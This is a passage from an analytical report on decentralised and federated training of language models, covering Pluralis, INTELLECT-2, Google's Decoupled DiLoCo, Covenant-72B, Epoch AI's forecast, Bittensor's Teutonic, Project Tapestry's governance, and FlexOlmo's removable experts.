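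Pluralis, the start-up where Snewin works, gets around this with a new model design, which it calls Subspace Networks and Epoch AI calls Protocol Models. The layers can only produce activations within a small region that all the nodes know. A node can therefore send about 40 numbers per token instead of 4,096, and the next node can rebuild the full set exactly. Similarly, someone who knows that a point lies on a particular tabletop needs two coordinates to find it instead of three. This cuts the five seconds to 0.05.

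Nothing is lost in transit, but the restriction limits what each layer can compute. Pluralis reports that a model of this kind with eight billion parameters performed about as well as a standard one. According to Snewin, an outside group has reproduced the design with one billion parameters. These results are encouraging, but the restriction could still hurt performance in a much larger model.

Unequal and unreliable machines caused more trouble. Pluralis tested the system in a public run with more than 1,700 consumer GPUs, some of which took about five times as long as others to process a batch. Its software sends more work to faster machines and finds a replacement when one drops out. At first it gave new machines work immediately to measure their speed. This slowed the others down when slow machines kept joining and leaving, so the team moved new machines to the end of the queue.

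Nodes that hold the same layers also have to average their updates, and these exchanges often failed because a participant had dropped out. Sometimes a node could average with only a tenth of its peers. The team let training continue even though the copies would drift apart, and partly corrected the drift by averaging a small selection of parameters after every five updates. Snewin does not report how much this reduced model quality.

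Toth and Oprisa measured the effect of missing updates, but only in small simulated tests of BlockTrain, in which each node trains a block of layers towards its own objective without waiting for the other blocks. When 86 percent of updates arrived in time, the loss was 1.91, the same as when all of them did. It was 2.16 at 61 percent and 2.29 at 22 percent. Raising the share from 22 to 86 percent meant waiting longer for slow nodes, which roughly doubled the simulated running time.

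Long documents create another problem, because the activations for a single text may not fit on one GPU. Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues (2026), in *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training*, split the text between nodes. They compress what the nodes exchange by more than 95 percent, and handle texts of over 100,000 tokens on connections of 300 megabits a second. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) uses model splitting to fine-tune existing open-weight models. It reports over 40 times the speed of uncompressed training on slow connections, with no loss of quality. This may be the more useful result for small groups, since fine-tuning a good model takes much less compute than building one.

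### Reinforcement learning with slightly old copies

Developers now also train language models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and a program scores the answers. Training then makes the model more likely to use the reasoning that led to high-scoring answers. This stage is easier to spread over the internet than pre-training because most of the computation goes into producing the attempts. A node producing attempts needs a copy of the model, but it does not have to calculate gradients or wait for other nodes, and it sends back only text.

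In asynchronous reinforcement learning, the nodes keep generating attempts with an older copy of the model, typically two to five updates behind, while the new one downloads. If every attempt had to come from the newest version, they would still waste time waiting for each update. Because these attempts come from an older copy, the training nodes must run each one through the current model before learning from it, which takes some extra computation.

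The start-up Prime Intellect used this method to train INTELLECT-2 from an existing model of 32 billion parameters, with more than 800 nodes. Its software compared several attempts at each problem and discarded the set if all were equally good or bad, since there was nothing to learn from it. Producing the attempts took four times as much compute as the training itself, so about four-fifths of the work could go to scattered machines.

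Downloads still limit who can take part. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, a 32-billion-parameter model is 64 gigabytes, which takes 17 minutes to download at 500 megabits a second and nearly two and a half hours at 60. A contributor on the slower line would fall behind if the model changed every few minutes. Reinforcement learning also has to start from a capable model, so somebody must already have paid for pre-training. Prime Intellect trained the larger successor model, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting.

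### Google's version for machines that fail

In most versions of DiLoCo, every node still has to wait for the slowest one at each exchange. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), which Google published in April, describes a version in which nodes never wait. Google divides its chips into a few large groups, and each group trains its own copy of the model at its own pace. A central program on ordinary processors collects one part of the model at a time, merges whatever has arrived, and sends the result back.

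The program needs an update from only one group to proceed, but it waits briefly for others if there is time to spare. It gives more weight to updates from groups that have processed more text. If a group breaks down, the others carry on, and when it returns it can copy the current state from one of them.

To test this, the team trained a model with five billion parameters on a trillion tokens and simulated hardware failures. They assumed that each chip fails once a year on average, so a chip would fail every 26 seconds in a system with 1.2 million of them. Ordinary training, even with software that quickly reorganises the remaining chips, would spend 58 percent of its time on useful work, compared with 88 percent for training with eight independent groups. The two methods scored almost the same on text tests (69.7 and 69.8) and slightly differently on image tests (59.4 and 58.6).

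The system was simulated. The team had only thousands of real chips and generated the failures from a statistical model. The advantage is also smaller with fewer chips. At 150,000 simulated chips, the figures were 88 and 98 percent.

A separate test on real hardware mixed two types of Google chip, so the slowest group ran 18 percent slower than the fastest, and the team added random delays. When the central program waited for all eight groups, the chips did useful work 84 percent of the time. When it waited for only one, they were always busy, but the model's average score on images fell from 37.6 to 25.7. The short extra wait brought the score back to 37.0 without leaving any chips idle. This suggests that unequal machines need not ruin a model in volunteer projects either, if the software allows some time for the slower ones, though speeds in a volunteer network differ by far more than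 18 percent.

The method can also use chips that are free for only part of the day. In one experiment, four groups of chips trained throughout and up to twelve more joined from time to time. This cut the training time by 38 percent, compared with 20 percent for ordinary training with the same extra chips. With only four extra groups, the method cut the time by 25 percent, while ordinary training became slightly slower because adding the groups took time.

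Large companies therefore have their own reasons to develop these techniques. Epoch AI notes that Google DeepMind and Meta have done much of the research, partly because the techniques help them reuse older hardware and cope with breakdowns. Google's design assumes that no group of chips will send deliberately false results, which is reasonable when one company owns them all. An open project can copy the published algorithm, but it has to add checks on what strangers send in and find people willing to lend their chips.

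## What decentralised training has produced and how far it can grow

Start-ups have found enough willing hardware owners to train models of up to 72 billion parameters over the internet. The table lists the five main runs. Its compute figures for models pre-trained from scratch come from the six-FLOP rule. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on school and university subjects. Each question has four possible answers, so a model that guesses scores about 25 percent.

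| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Nodes | Who could join | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14, with 112 H100s | Approved contributors | 32.7% on MMLU |
| Consilience 40B, first run (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | – | Approved contributors | 24.2% on MMLU |
| INTELLECT-2 (2025) | 32 billion | Reinforcement learning only | – | More than 800 | Outside nodes, to produce attempts at problems | A further-trained version of an existing model, QwQ-32B |
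| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | At most 20 in each round | Anyone with at least eight B200s | 67.1% on MMLU |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 330 over 40 days | Anyone who passed checks on hardware and connection | Loss close to that of a centralised run |

The MMLU scores come from Lidin and colleagues, who trained Covenant-72B. They report that both INTELLECT-1 and Consilience admitted only contributors on an approved list. Tom's Guide's *Is this the future of AI?* reports that contributors to INTELLECT-1 had to rent H100s through Prime Intellect's platform, at about $20 an hour, so a university with idle chips could not connect them. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* describes Psyche, the network behind Consilience, as open to anyone, but this was evidently still a plan during the first run.

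The early models were weak. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 was about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a much smaller model trained with a similar amount of compute. Consilience was trained with almost five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 but did no better than guessing on MMLU. The two models also differed in training method and data, so the score alone isn't enough to tell whether decentralisation caused the poor result.

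### Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B is the largest of these runs and the first big one without an approved list of participants. The start-up Covenant AI organised it on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people in its own currency, TAO, for supplying computing and other services. Bittensor is divided into "subnets", each rewarding one kind of work, and this run used subnet 3. According to *Checkpoint One*, an update published under the project's earlier name, Templar, training began on 12 September 2025 with a target of at least 1.2 trillion tokens. It finished with about 1.1 trillion.

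The nodes exchanged updates for 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of training, so they were computing 94.5 percent of the time. INTELLECT-1 reached 82 percent with a model one-seventh the size. The organisers used updates from at most 20 nodes per round, and 16.9 on average. Updates from about seven more nodes typically went unused, either because they failed a quality check or because the organisers kept a few spare nodes to replace any that dropped out.

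Uneven participation affected the training. Developers normally shrink the size of each training step on a fixed schedule, based on how much text they expect to process. Covenant AI had too few nodes to reach its target on time, so partway through, it extended the schedule by holding the step size constant for 13,500 steps.

The model was trained in about 6,190 rounds, which would take 91 days at the reported pace. On average, about 135 B200 chips were contributing. Clark, in *ImportAI 449*, puts the maximum at about 160 chips and notes that developers of frontier models use tens or hundreds of thousands. Isambard-AI, the British public supercomputer, could do the same amount of computing in under three days at 40 percent of its rated speed. Two of the UK's largest Innovator awards would provide almost as much computing as the training used.

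### The comparison with Llama 2

Covenant-72B's best-known result is a score of 67.1 percent on MMLU, compared with 65.6 percent for Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. Lidin and colleagues also tested K2, a 65-billion-parameter open model from the LLM360 project, and ran six other tests of science knowledge and everyday reasoning. The table includes Covenant-72B's scores from just before a short final stage of pre-training.

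| Test (% correct) | Covenant-72B before final stage | Covenant-72B | K2 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 62.5 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.4 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 81.2 | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| PIQA | 82.2 | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.4 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| HellaSwag | 81.4 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande | 75.7 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

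Llama 2 is ahead on five of the seven tests. Covenant-72B's lead on MMLU comes entirely from the final stage of training, before which Llama 2 was three points ahead. In that stage, which covered 14 billion tokens, just over 1 percent of the total, the team switched from web text to a mixture with more mathematics, code and worked instructions. The same change of data could also have raised the score of a model trained in a data centre.

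Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not controlled. The models differ in their training text, how they split text into tokens, their training settings and the amount of text, which was 2 trillion tokens for Llama 2. Covenant-72B took a little under 60 percent as much compute as Llama 2. Developers learned a good deal about choosing and cleaning data between the two runs, so better data could account for all of this apparent efficiency and hide a loss from training over the internet.

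A fair test of decentralised training would compare it with training the same model on the same text in one place. Covenant AI did this only in small experiments, where its method did better than ordinary training on MMLU and the two ARC tests. Pluralis made a closer comparison at full size. *Agora* reports that the loss of Pluralis's 8.6-billion-parameter model stayed close to that of a centralised reference run throughout training. This result is better evidence than the Llama comparison that decentralised training need not make a model worse, but it comes from a model an eighth of the size.

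The team then fine-tuned Covenant-72B for conversation without using the network. The chat version scored 26.3 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 19.1 percent for K2's chat version and 10.7 percent for Llama 2's. On school-level word problems it scored 63.9 percent, below the 79.0 percent for K2's chat version. Clark says the model would have been pleasing to use in 2023 or 2024 but is a bit old-fashioned for 2026.

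### An exchange in 70 seconds

Lidin and colleagues report limits at "each node" of 500 megabits a second for downloads and 110 for uploads. At those speeds, an exchange could not finish in 70 seconds. Uploading one 2-gigabyte update would take 145 seconds, and the downloads would also take far longer than 70 seconds.

The figures fit much better if the limits applied to each GPU. A node with eight GPUs could download at 4 gigabits a second and upload at 0.88 gigabits a second. Uploading would take 18 seconds, and downloading the updates from an average round would take just over a minute. Lidin and colleagues also cite an earlier run with eight billion parameters and 15 nodes, where an exchange under the same limits took 12 seconds. With the same compression, the upload alone would take about 16 seconds if the limit applied to the node, but only 2 seconds if it applied to each GPU.

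The paper doesn't mention a limit per GPU, so this is an inference from the arithmetic. If the limits applied to whole nodes, a full exchange among 20 of them would take more than 12 minutes, and the chips would be computing about 62 percent of the time. The run would still have been possible but would have taken about 50 percent longer. The reported 94.5 percent probably reflects connections of several gigabits a second, which are normal in a data centre and rare in a home.

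### What it costs to join

Cruz, in *Orion-100B* (2026), writes that "almost no one can join" Covenant AI's scheme, and estimates that renting eight B200s cost about $50 an hour in mid-2026. Cruz works for Macrocosmos, which runs a rival project on Bittensor and has an interest in making Covenant AI's requirements look expensive. But the estimate comes to $6.25 per chip per hour, which is plausible for a data-centre GPU much faster than an H100. At that price, renting all eight for the full 91 days would have cost a contributor about $109,000.

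Contributors earned tokens for their work, so they could hope to recover the money. This makes them more like small cloud companies than volunteers.

Little is known outside the project about who did get in. Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 participant IDs on the blockchain over the whole run, which they treat as a minimum because an ID can change hands. The number of separate organisations could be lower, since one company can register several IDs, and the paper does not identify the participants. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes them as "anonymous miners on home internet connections", but this is very hard to believe because each had eight B200s.

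Pooling didn't make the run especially cheap, either. At Cruz's price, the chips whose updates counted would have cost about $1.8 million. The Allen Institute for AI put the chip time for Olmo 3 at $2.75 million, and Olmo 3's main training stage alone used more than twice as much compute as the pooled run. The two estimates assume different chips and rental prices, but they provide no evidence that pooling saved money.

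### Runs on consumer hardware

Pluralis splits the model between contributors, so people with much less equipment can contribute. Its earlier public test used a 7.5-billion-parameter model. For Pluralis-8B, 330 contributor nodes, most of them consumer GPUs, joined a total of 669 times and left 607 times over 40 days. The system processed about 170,000 tokens a second. Per unit of computing power, it processed 63 percent as many tokens as a centralised system of H100s.

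Pluralis still turned many people away because it required a connection of 200 megabits a second and a round-trip delay of no more than 80 milliseconds. A typical home connection, with uploads of about 60 megabits a second, would not have qualified. In the team's earlier simulations, slower connections often could not finish exchanging parameters in time.

New nodes also had to catch up before they could contribute, because a node's copy of its part of the model was usually out of date by the time it had downloaded. For the first 400 steps the node only received updates, and for the next 100 it trained on real text without influencing the shared model. Somebody who could spare a computer only for an occasional evening would have spent much of that time waiting.

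The company did some of the most important work itself. It ran the first and last parts of the model on cloud machines, and only its nodes averaged the parameters, so that an unreliable contributor could not spoil the result. *Agora* says that the run "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes". Unlike Covenant-72B, however, it was open to people with ordinary hardware.

Training Pluralis-8B took a small amount of computing, about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP. That is less than two of the UK's Gateway awards for first-time users would provide with the chips running at 40 percent of their rated speed. A researcher who only wants a model of this size would find it much easier to apply for such awards than to recruit hundreds of strangers to help train it.

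Macrocosmos has tried a similar design with far more parameters. Its Orion-100B run split a 100-billion-parameter model into 16 parts and kept three copies of each, on 48 rented A100s in five American data centres. A single A100 cost as little as $1.25 an hour, a fortieth of the price of a Covenant-72B node. During training, Orion-100B did about as much computing per dollar as Covenant-72B, according to the speeds and prices the two projects report. Small contributors can therefore be nearly as efficient as large ones.

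But training of Orion-100B stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens because of the cost. At its speed of 9,000 tokens a second, reaching Covenant-72B's 1.1 trillion tokens would take almost four years. Macrocosmos chose all the machines, and their typical upload speed was 856 megabits a second, so the company has yet to show that the system works on strangers' home computers. It plans to add mixed hardware, outside contributors and consumer machines in later runs.

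Some projects have barely started. According to its page, Crowd-v1, a small model from CrowdGPT, is a set of random parameters for a community to train and should not be used as a chatbot.

### Epoch AI's forecast

In December 2025, Epoch AI asked whether such runs, then about a thousandth the size of the largest, could catch up with the frontier. They had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20 times a year, while frontier training grew about 5 times a year. If both trends continued, the gap after t years would be

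1,000 × (5 ÷ 20)^t,

which reaches 1 after five years. Epoch AI's own estimate is five and a half, which corresponds to a starting gap of about 2,000.

Epoch AI thinks slow connections are unlikely to stop this growth soon. INTELLECT-1 used only basic methods, exchanging updates every 100 steps with 8 bits for each number. Using 4 bits and sending a quarter of the values would cut the traffic eightfold, enough for a model eight times as large. Since larger models also need more text, such a run could use about 64 times the compute. Sending updates while training continues might allow another factor of four.

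Covenant-72B supports half of this argument. Its model was seven times as large as INTELLECT-1's but trained on only a tenth more text, so it used 8 times the compute instead of 64. Compression made the larger model possible, but the project did not have enough chips to train it for longer.

The supply of chips is also Epoch AI's main doubt. It compares decentralised training with two other networks that many people joined. Folding@home, a project in which volunteers' computers simulate the movement of proteins for medical research, peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 operations a second in 2020. Over 100 days, that would come to

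2.43 × 10^18 × 100 × 86,400 ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP,

about as much as it took to train GPT-4. The other network is Bitcoin, whose miners own equipment worth roughly $30 billion. The same money would buy an AI data centre drawing a gigawatt, which could train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

Folding@home shows that a good cause can attract an enormous number of volunteers, but it is an optimistic guide to what they could contribute to AI training. Its capacity peaked early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when people had an unusually strong reason to help. Long (2024), in *Decentralized Training Looms*, puts that peak at only 1.2 × 10^18 and stresses that normal capacity was much lower. Protein simulations also split easily into separate jobs that a home computer can work on for hours without data from any other, whereas nodes training a model have to keep exchanging results.

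Long, who works at Pluralis, argues that paying people is the way to overcome the limits of volunteering. Bitcoin mining used about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, roughly seventy times what Meta's planned stock of 350,000 H100s would have drawn. Bitcoin's machines cannot train AI models, so the comparison shows only how much people will invest for a reward. Miners buy equipment because they expect to sell the coins. A training network also has to find buyers for its token, or sell enough access to its models to pay contributors, and none has yet done this on a scale close to Bitcoin's.

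Epoch AI concludes that decentralised runs could grow to between 50 and 5,000 times their 2025 size, and that the rapid growth could last three to six years. That estimate of how long it could last looks too high. At 20 times a year, runs would reach the lower figure in 16 months and the higher one in under three years, so growth would have to slow well before the five years they need to catch up with the frontier. Meanwhile, at 5 times a year, the largest frontier runs would grow from their late-2025 size to the Bitcoin-sized limit in about a year. Epoch AI's broader conclusion that decentralised training won't catch up this decade is therefore, if anything, cautious.

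One of Epoch AI's figures also makes the gap between decentralised networks and frontier data centres look too small. Epoch put the network training Covenant-72B at 9 × 10^17 FLOP a second, about 300 times less than a frontier data centre. At that speed, training would have taken six days. But the total compute and the number of rounds imply an average of about 6 × 10^16 FLOP a second, some 5,000 times less than the data centre.

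### What happened in 2026

If training compute had grown 20-fold a year from Consilience's first run, the largest decentralised run would have reached about 6 × 10^24 FLOP by the end of 2026. Covenant-72B used a twelfth of that, or 1.7 times as much compute as Consilience, and no later run with published figures used more. This is only one year, and the trend rests on a handful of record runs, so a single well-funded project could restore it. But the year's runs do not support the idea that decentralised training is closing the gap.

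Bittensor's subnet 3 was supposed to provide the next large increase in model size. Covenant AI left the network in April 2026 after a dispute over who controlled it. Within days, Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves, known as Const, relaunched the subnet as Teutonic and promised to go from 72 billion parameters to a trillion. *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking*, an article on the Bittensor enthusiasts' site TAO Daily, quotes his timetable of one week for a one-billion-parameter model and one month for 30 billion. BlockEden.xyz reported that the trillion-parameter run would take place in mid-to-late May.

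The subnet instead started with small models and moved to larger ones. TAO Daily's *Everything Bittensor Shipped in 7 Days* records the end of a training run for a one-billion-parameter model and the start of one for a 3.3-billion-parameter model. The largest trained model the subnet had released by August, published as dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* (2026), has 8.6 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of the promised number. The competition that produced it ran from 2 June to 10 August.

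Teutonic also replaced joint training with a series of contests. Each contributor takes the current best version of the model, trains it alone by any method, and submits the result. A submission becomes the new best version if it predicts a set of test passages better by a clear enough margin. Challengers won 203 of the 2,163 contests. This design removes the need for frequent exchanges over the internet and rewards people who find better data or settings. But each contributor has to be able to train the whole model without help. At 12 bytes per parameter, ordinary training of a trillion-parameter model takes 12 terabytes of memory, so a contest at that scale would exclude even more people than Covenant-72B did.

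Teutonic-I reportedly scored 75.3 percent on MMLU, eight points more than Covenant-72B, which has eight times as many parameters. According to dendriteholdings, though, nobody has reproduced the scores independently, and the page does not name the 12 datasets or say whether anyone checked them for test questions. Other people cannot run the model properly because the page also lacks the file that converts text into tokens. There is no total for the compute that all the competitors used, including the 1,960 losing attempts, so it is hard to judge the method's efficiency from this result.

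A larger model is in preparation. *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*, by greyAll, describes a starting version with 110 billion parameters, all still random. As a mixture-of-experts model, it uses only about 7.3 billion of them for each token, so training it would take less compute per token than training Teutonic-I.

Elsewhere on Bittensor, Victor reports in *Bittensor This Week*, a developer at the Chutes subnet trained a 176-billion-parameter model across four nodes on the internet. The run demonstrated that the software works at that size. Like Orion-100B, it also shows that parameter count is a poor measure of progress, since a project can start training a huge model and stop long before the model has learned much.

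One large donation can let an open project train at a larger scale. Marin, which publishes its code, experiments and training logs, began training a 535-billion-parameter model in 2026 on computing donated by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a plan to train on 18 trillion tokens, using 23 billion parameters for each, with pre-training expected to finish on 1 December. This would take about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B. Outsiders can follow the run live and inspect how it works without supplying any chips, but the run depends on one donor.

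## Joint model-building projects and who decides in them

Supplying chips, data or labour for a shared model does not give anyone control over it, meaning the power to change or block choices about how it is built. The owners of the B200s that trained Covenant-72B could decide when to connect and disconnect their machines, but Covenant AI chose the model's size and training text. Many projects offer something in between, such as a chance to advise the organisers or a right to leave with a copy of the model. Leaving with a copy makes a participant independent but gives it no influence over what the others build next.

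A shared project has to decide at least six things:

- what data to train on, and in what proportions
- how large the model should be, how it should work and how long to train it
- who may join, and who can remove a member
- which safety tests to run, and what result would stop a release
- whether to publish the parameters, and on what terms
- how to divide the credit and any income

One of these decisions can determine another. When Covenant AI chose 72 billion parameters and a method in which every node holds the full model, it also limited membership to people with eight data-centre GPUs. Late decisions can matter too, such as the change of training text near the end of Covenant-72B's pre-training.

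### Project Tapestry

Project Tapestry aims to involve institutions from many countries in building one model. The AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, launched it in April 2026. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who chairs the company AMI Labs, joined as chief science adviser. In the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026), LeCun argues that open-weight models leave most people out of the important choices: "Most of the world downloads the result. Almost no one shapes the process."

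About 30 researchers and institutional partners met in Paris that May to plan the project. According to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* (2026), they want a base model that can compete with frontier models, because people will keep using foreign models if the local ones are much worse. Each country, industry or institution could then adapt the base into a "sovereign derivative", a version it owns and controls.

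The members at the end of the first experiment were Monash University in Australia, Stony Brook University in the United States, the companies Flower Labs and Aitomatic, and BharatGen, which builds AI models for India with public funding. OpenMined, Common Crawl and the GSMA, which represents mobile phone operators, joined for the next stage. The AI Alliance announced in June that Vietnam's National Innovation Center and the technology company FPT are also involved.

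*Consortium Training* (Wampler, 2026) calls the design "N+1". One central node handles training and coordination, and tens of "sovereign nodes" train on data they control. Training works much like federated averaging, except that the central node reviews each node's changes before merging them. The participants are also fewer and larger than in a network of phones, and they do more training between exchanges.

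Partners can choose how far to share their data. They can publish it, let the consortium train on it without redistributing it, train on it locally and share only the parameter changes, or use it only in their own derivative model. A national archive and a ministry with tax records could therefore join on different terms.

The AI Alliance says no single authority controls the run, but its operating model includes "centralized technical integration", and the June announcement describes a base model "developed centrally". Whoever runs the centre can decide which changes enter the shared model, even without seeing the partners' data. Under the launch announcement, a board of representatives from "major contributing organizations" would govern the project. Without a definition of "major", a small university cannot tell whether it would have a seat on the board or only receive a copy of the model.

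### What the technology can guarantee

Christopher Nguyễn, Aitomatic's chief executive and Tapestry's chief architect, wants to prevent what he calls capture. "You can't participate and then have things yanked from you," he told the Paris workshop, for instance when a partner changes its business strategy. He wants the system's design, as well as policy, to prevent this.

Technical design can protect some of a partner's independence. A partner that trains on its own computers can keep its data there, and one that has downloaded an openly licensed model can keep using it after a dispute. But no technical design can make the project's coordinator accept a partner's next update, pay for another training run or give due weight to a partner's objections. The AI Alliance's launch page, *Project Tapestry* (2026), goes too far when it describes national, cultural and industrial sovereignty as enforceable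 without relying on policy or goodwill.

At the workshop, Wampler, who co-leads the architecture, accepted that algorithmic safeguards are not enough. He proposed borrowing from open-source software, where maintainers review each contribution, keep a version history and can reverse bad changes. An unofficial copy of a small demonstration program, *Tapestry Consortium Training PoC*, illustrates how this might work. In it, a coordinator governs the base model, rejects changes below a minimum quality and applies an "anti-capture cap", presumably to stop one partner from dominating. The partners would still have to agree on who sets the minimum and the cap.

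Reversing a change is harder in a model than in ordinary software. Suppose a ministry's update moves a parameter from 5 to 6, and the other partners' later training moves it to 6.5. Subtracting the ministry's change gives 5.5. But the others trained from 6, and if they had started from 5 they might have ended at 5.2, so the ministry's data still affect the result. The subtraction may also damage the model, because the other parameters have adapted to the higher value. To remove the ministry's influence completely, the partners would have to go back to the version before the update and repeat all the later training.

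The partners also cannot keep their updates fully secret and have them fully reviewed. The AI Alliance's technical site, *Project Tapestry*, lists a working group that will consider secure aggregation, which would stop maintainers from inspecting or reversing individual updates. The partners could let a trusted reviewer see each update, or accept weaker checks on one another.

### Tapestry's first experiment

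The first experiment, Milestone Zero, ended on 1 September 2026. Four sites trained and tuned shared models by exchanging only parameters, while all training data stayed in place. BharatGen and Monash provided two of the sites, and the others were in Sydney and Virginia. There were two separate trials, and each probably linked only two sites, since the plan for the next stage is to move "from two nodes to many".

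According to the AI Alliance, halving the number of times the sites merged their models made the result about a third worse when the total amount of training stayed the same. Douillard and colleagues found a much smaller effect with DiLoCo, where exchanging updates a twentieth as often raised perplexity by 2.9 percent. The two figures may use different measures, and sites in different countries may have had less similar data than DiLoCo's nodes. Halving the merges would also do more harm in a short run that had only a few. The AI Alliance's summary gives neither the measure nor the size of the models, so its figure is a poor guide to how a larger run would perform.

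Unequal hardware also limited what the sites learned from each other. The Indian site had more GPUs and a better network than the Australian one, so it finished processing its data first and merged only a couple of updates from its partner. The organisers could have made the Indian site wait, but that would have left expensive chips idle. If it doesn't wait, its model learns little from the Australian data, so this technical setting helps determine whose data influence the result. As in the drug companies' MELLODDY project, the largest contributors may benefit least.

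The system coped well with lost connections. When a partner dropped out, the remaining site kept training with the latest update it had, and no site waited beyond a fixed limit. This is useful evidence that institutions with different hardware can run such a system across borders. But the project's case depends on the claim that federated training can match ordinary training, and the summary includes no comparison between a merged model and one trained in a single place.

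The least favourable finding is that when the team continued pre-training a model on text grounded in a particular culture, its answers to surveys about values changed, but its behaviour in open-ended use did not change significantly. An early version of code for such a test, signed by a contributor named Jesse, compares the original model with one trained on culturally grounded text and another trained on ordinary text in the same language. This is a good comparison because a model might change its answers merely from reading more Vietnamese, say, without learning anything about Vietnamese values.

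This result matters for the division of power in Tapestry. Partners are supposed to accept a common base model because they can shape their own versions afterwards. If later training changes survey answers but little else, the people who choose the base model's data and design have more lasting influence than the project suggests. Other methods, such as fine-tuning on examples of good answers, might change behaviour more. The project has made closing this gap one of three tasks for its next stage, scheduled for September to November 2026.

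### Money and votes in Tapestry

The project does not yet have the funding its roadmap requires. It aims to train a small base model from scratch by the end of 2026 and to begin a frontier-scale effort in summer 2027 at the earliest, if it has enough computing power, data and capital by then. Even a training run at the bottom of the late-2025 frontier range would occupy all of Isambard-AI for about a year. A coalition might assemble that much computing power from several national machines, but each government would have to buy more chips or give up most of the time its own researchers have on them.

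The project's legal structure is also unfinished. The roadmap lists its initial governance and legal entity as in progress since September. The launch announcement described the AI Alliance's research organisation as a 501(c)(3), the US legal category for tax-exempt charities. In November 2026, the Alliance's website still listed its application for that status as pending. This need not stop the work, but tax-deductible donations depend on the outcome.

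The AI Alliance's general rules for its projects separate contributing from governing. The Alliance defines a "collaborator" as anyone who contributes in nearly any substantive way, and a "member" as an organisation that has committed to be an "anchor sponsor" of a major part of the programme. It says only members belong to the overall governance. For projects the Alliance runs itself, the rules require "community-driven" decisions but set out no voting system.

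If Tapestry follows these rules, its release policy is largely settled. For models it runs, the AI Alliance publishes the parameters under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and modify them, including for profit. A project that wants different terms, for example because of a safety concern, has to ask the board or its delegates for an exception. A provisional working group is to define what evidence is needed before anyone accepts claims about a model's safety. The group's description mentions only this power, not the greater power to stop a release.

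The project also has no formula yet for dividing credit and income, though it promises contributors recognition, "contribution accounting", better base models and a path to commercial returns. Any accounting method has to compare unlike things, such as a month of GPU time and a rare collection of spoken Marathi. Counting tokens would favour widely spoken languages, while counting chips would favour rich countries. The AI Alliance's *The Week AI Sovereignty Became an Engineering Discipline* reports that Kaushik Bhatta, who directs the Alliance's partnerships, argued at a June event that systems and incentives matter more than good intentions.

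### FlexOlmo and the right to withdraw

In Tapestry, everyone's changes end up in the same parameters. FlexOlmo, which the Allen Institute for AI published in 2025, puts each data owner's contribution in a separate part of the model so it can be removed later. FlexOlmo is a mixture-of-experts model. Some of its layers contain several alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small component called a router chooses which experts to use for each token.

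Building the model takes three steps:

1. The organisers train an ordinary model on public text and give each data owner a copy.
2. The owner adds a new expert beside the public one and trains it on private data. The public expert and the parts that all experts share stay fixed.
3. The owner hands over the trained expert, and the organisers combine it with the others without any further joint training.

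Because the public model is fixed, each owner's expert learns to work alongside the same public expert. The experts can therefore fit together even if their owners have never been in contact. The owners do not need to train at the same time or exchange updates every few minutes, so a fast site does not have to wait for a slow one.

The router has to work without having seen all the data together. Each expert i comes with a list of numbers, r_i, which starts as a summary of the owner's kind of text. The router multiplies this list by the model's current representation of the token, x, and adds up the products to get a score, r_i · x. It then turns the scores into shares:

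share of expert i = e^(r_i · x) ÷ (sum of e^(r_j · x) over the experts in use)

The layer's output is the average of the experts' outputs, weighted by these shares. If the public, news and code experts score 2, 1 and 0 on a token, their shares are 67, 24 and 9 percent. If the news publisher withdraws, the operator can delete the news expert and its list of numbers without retraining the model, and the shares become 88 percent for the public expert and 12 percent for the code expert.

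The institute tested this on 31 tasks with models of up to 37 billion parameters, 20 billion of them active for each token. It used public text and seven specialised collections, including news, code, mathematics and academic papers. Adding the specialised experts improved the average score by 41 percent over the public model alone. The combined model also beat earlier methods of merging separately trained models by about 10 percent, and did better than a standard mixture-of-experts model trained on all the data with the same compute. Removing the news expert hurt performance on news but had little effect on most other tasks.

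Part of the 41 percent gain comes from using a bigger model. The public model has about 7 billion parameters, and the combined one does nearly three times as much computation for each token. The comparison with the standard mixture-of-experts model is more informative, because it suggests that keeping the owners apart need not reduce performance much. But the institute assembled all seven collections itself as stand-ins for private data, so it didn't have to persuade reluctant publishers or deal with owners' poor records and broken servers.

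Withdrawal also works only on copies that the operator controls. If the institute has already published an expert, people who downloaded it can keep using it. A publisher that wants to be able to withdraw reliably should therefore insist that the operator keep the parameters private and run the model on its own servers, which gives the operator more power over everyone else. Owners with sensitive records would also need to use differential privacy when they train an expert.

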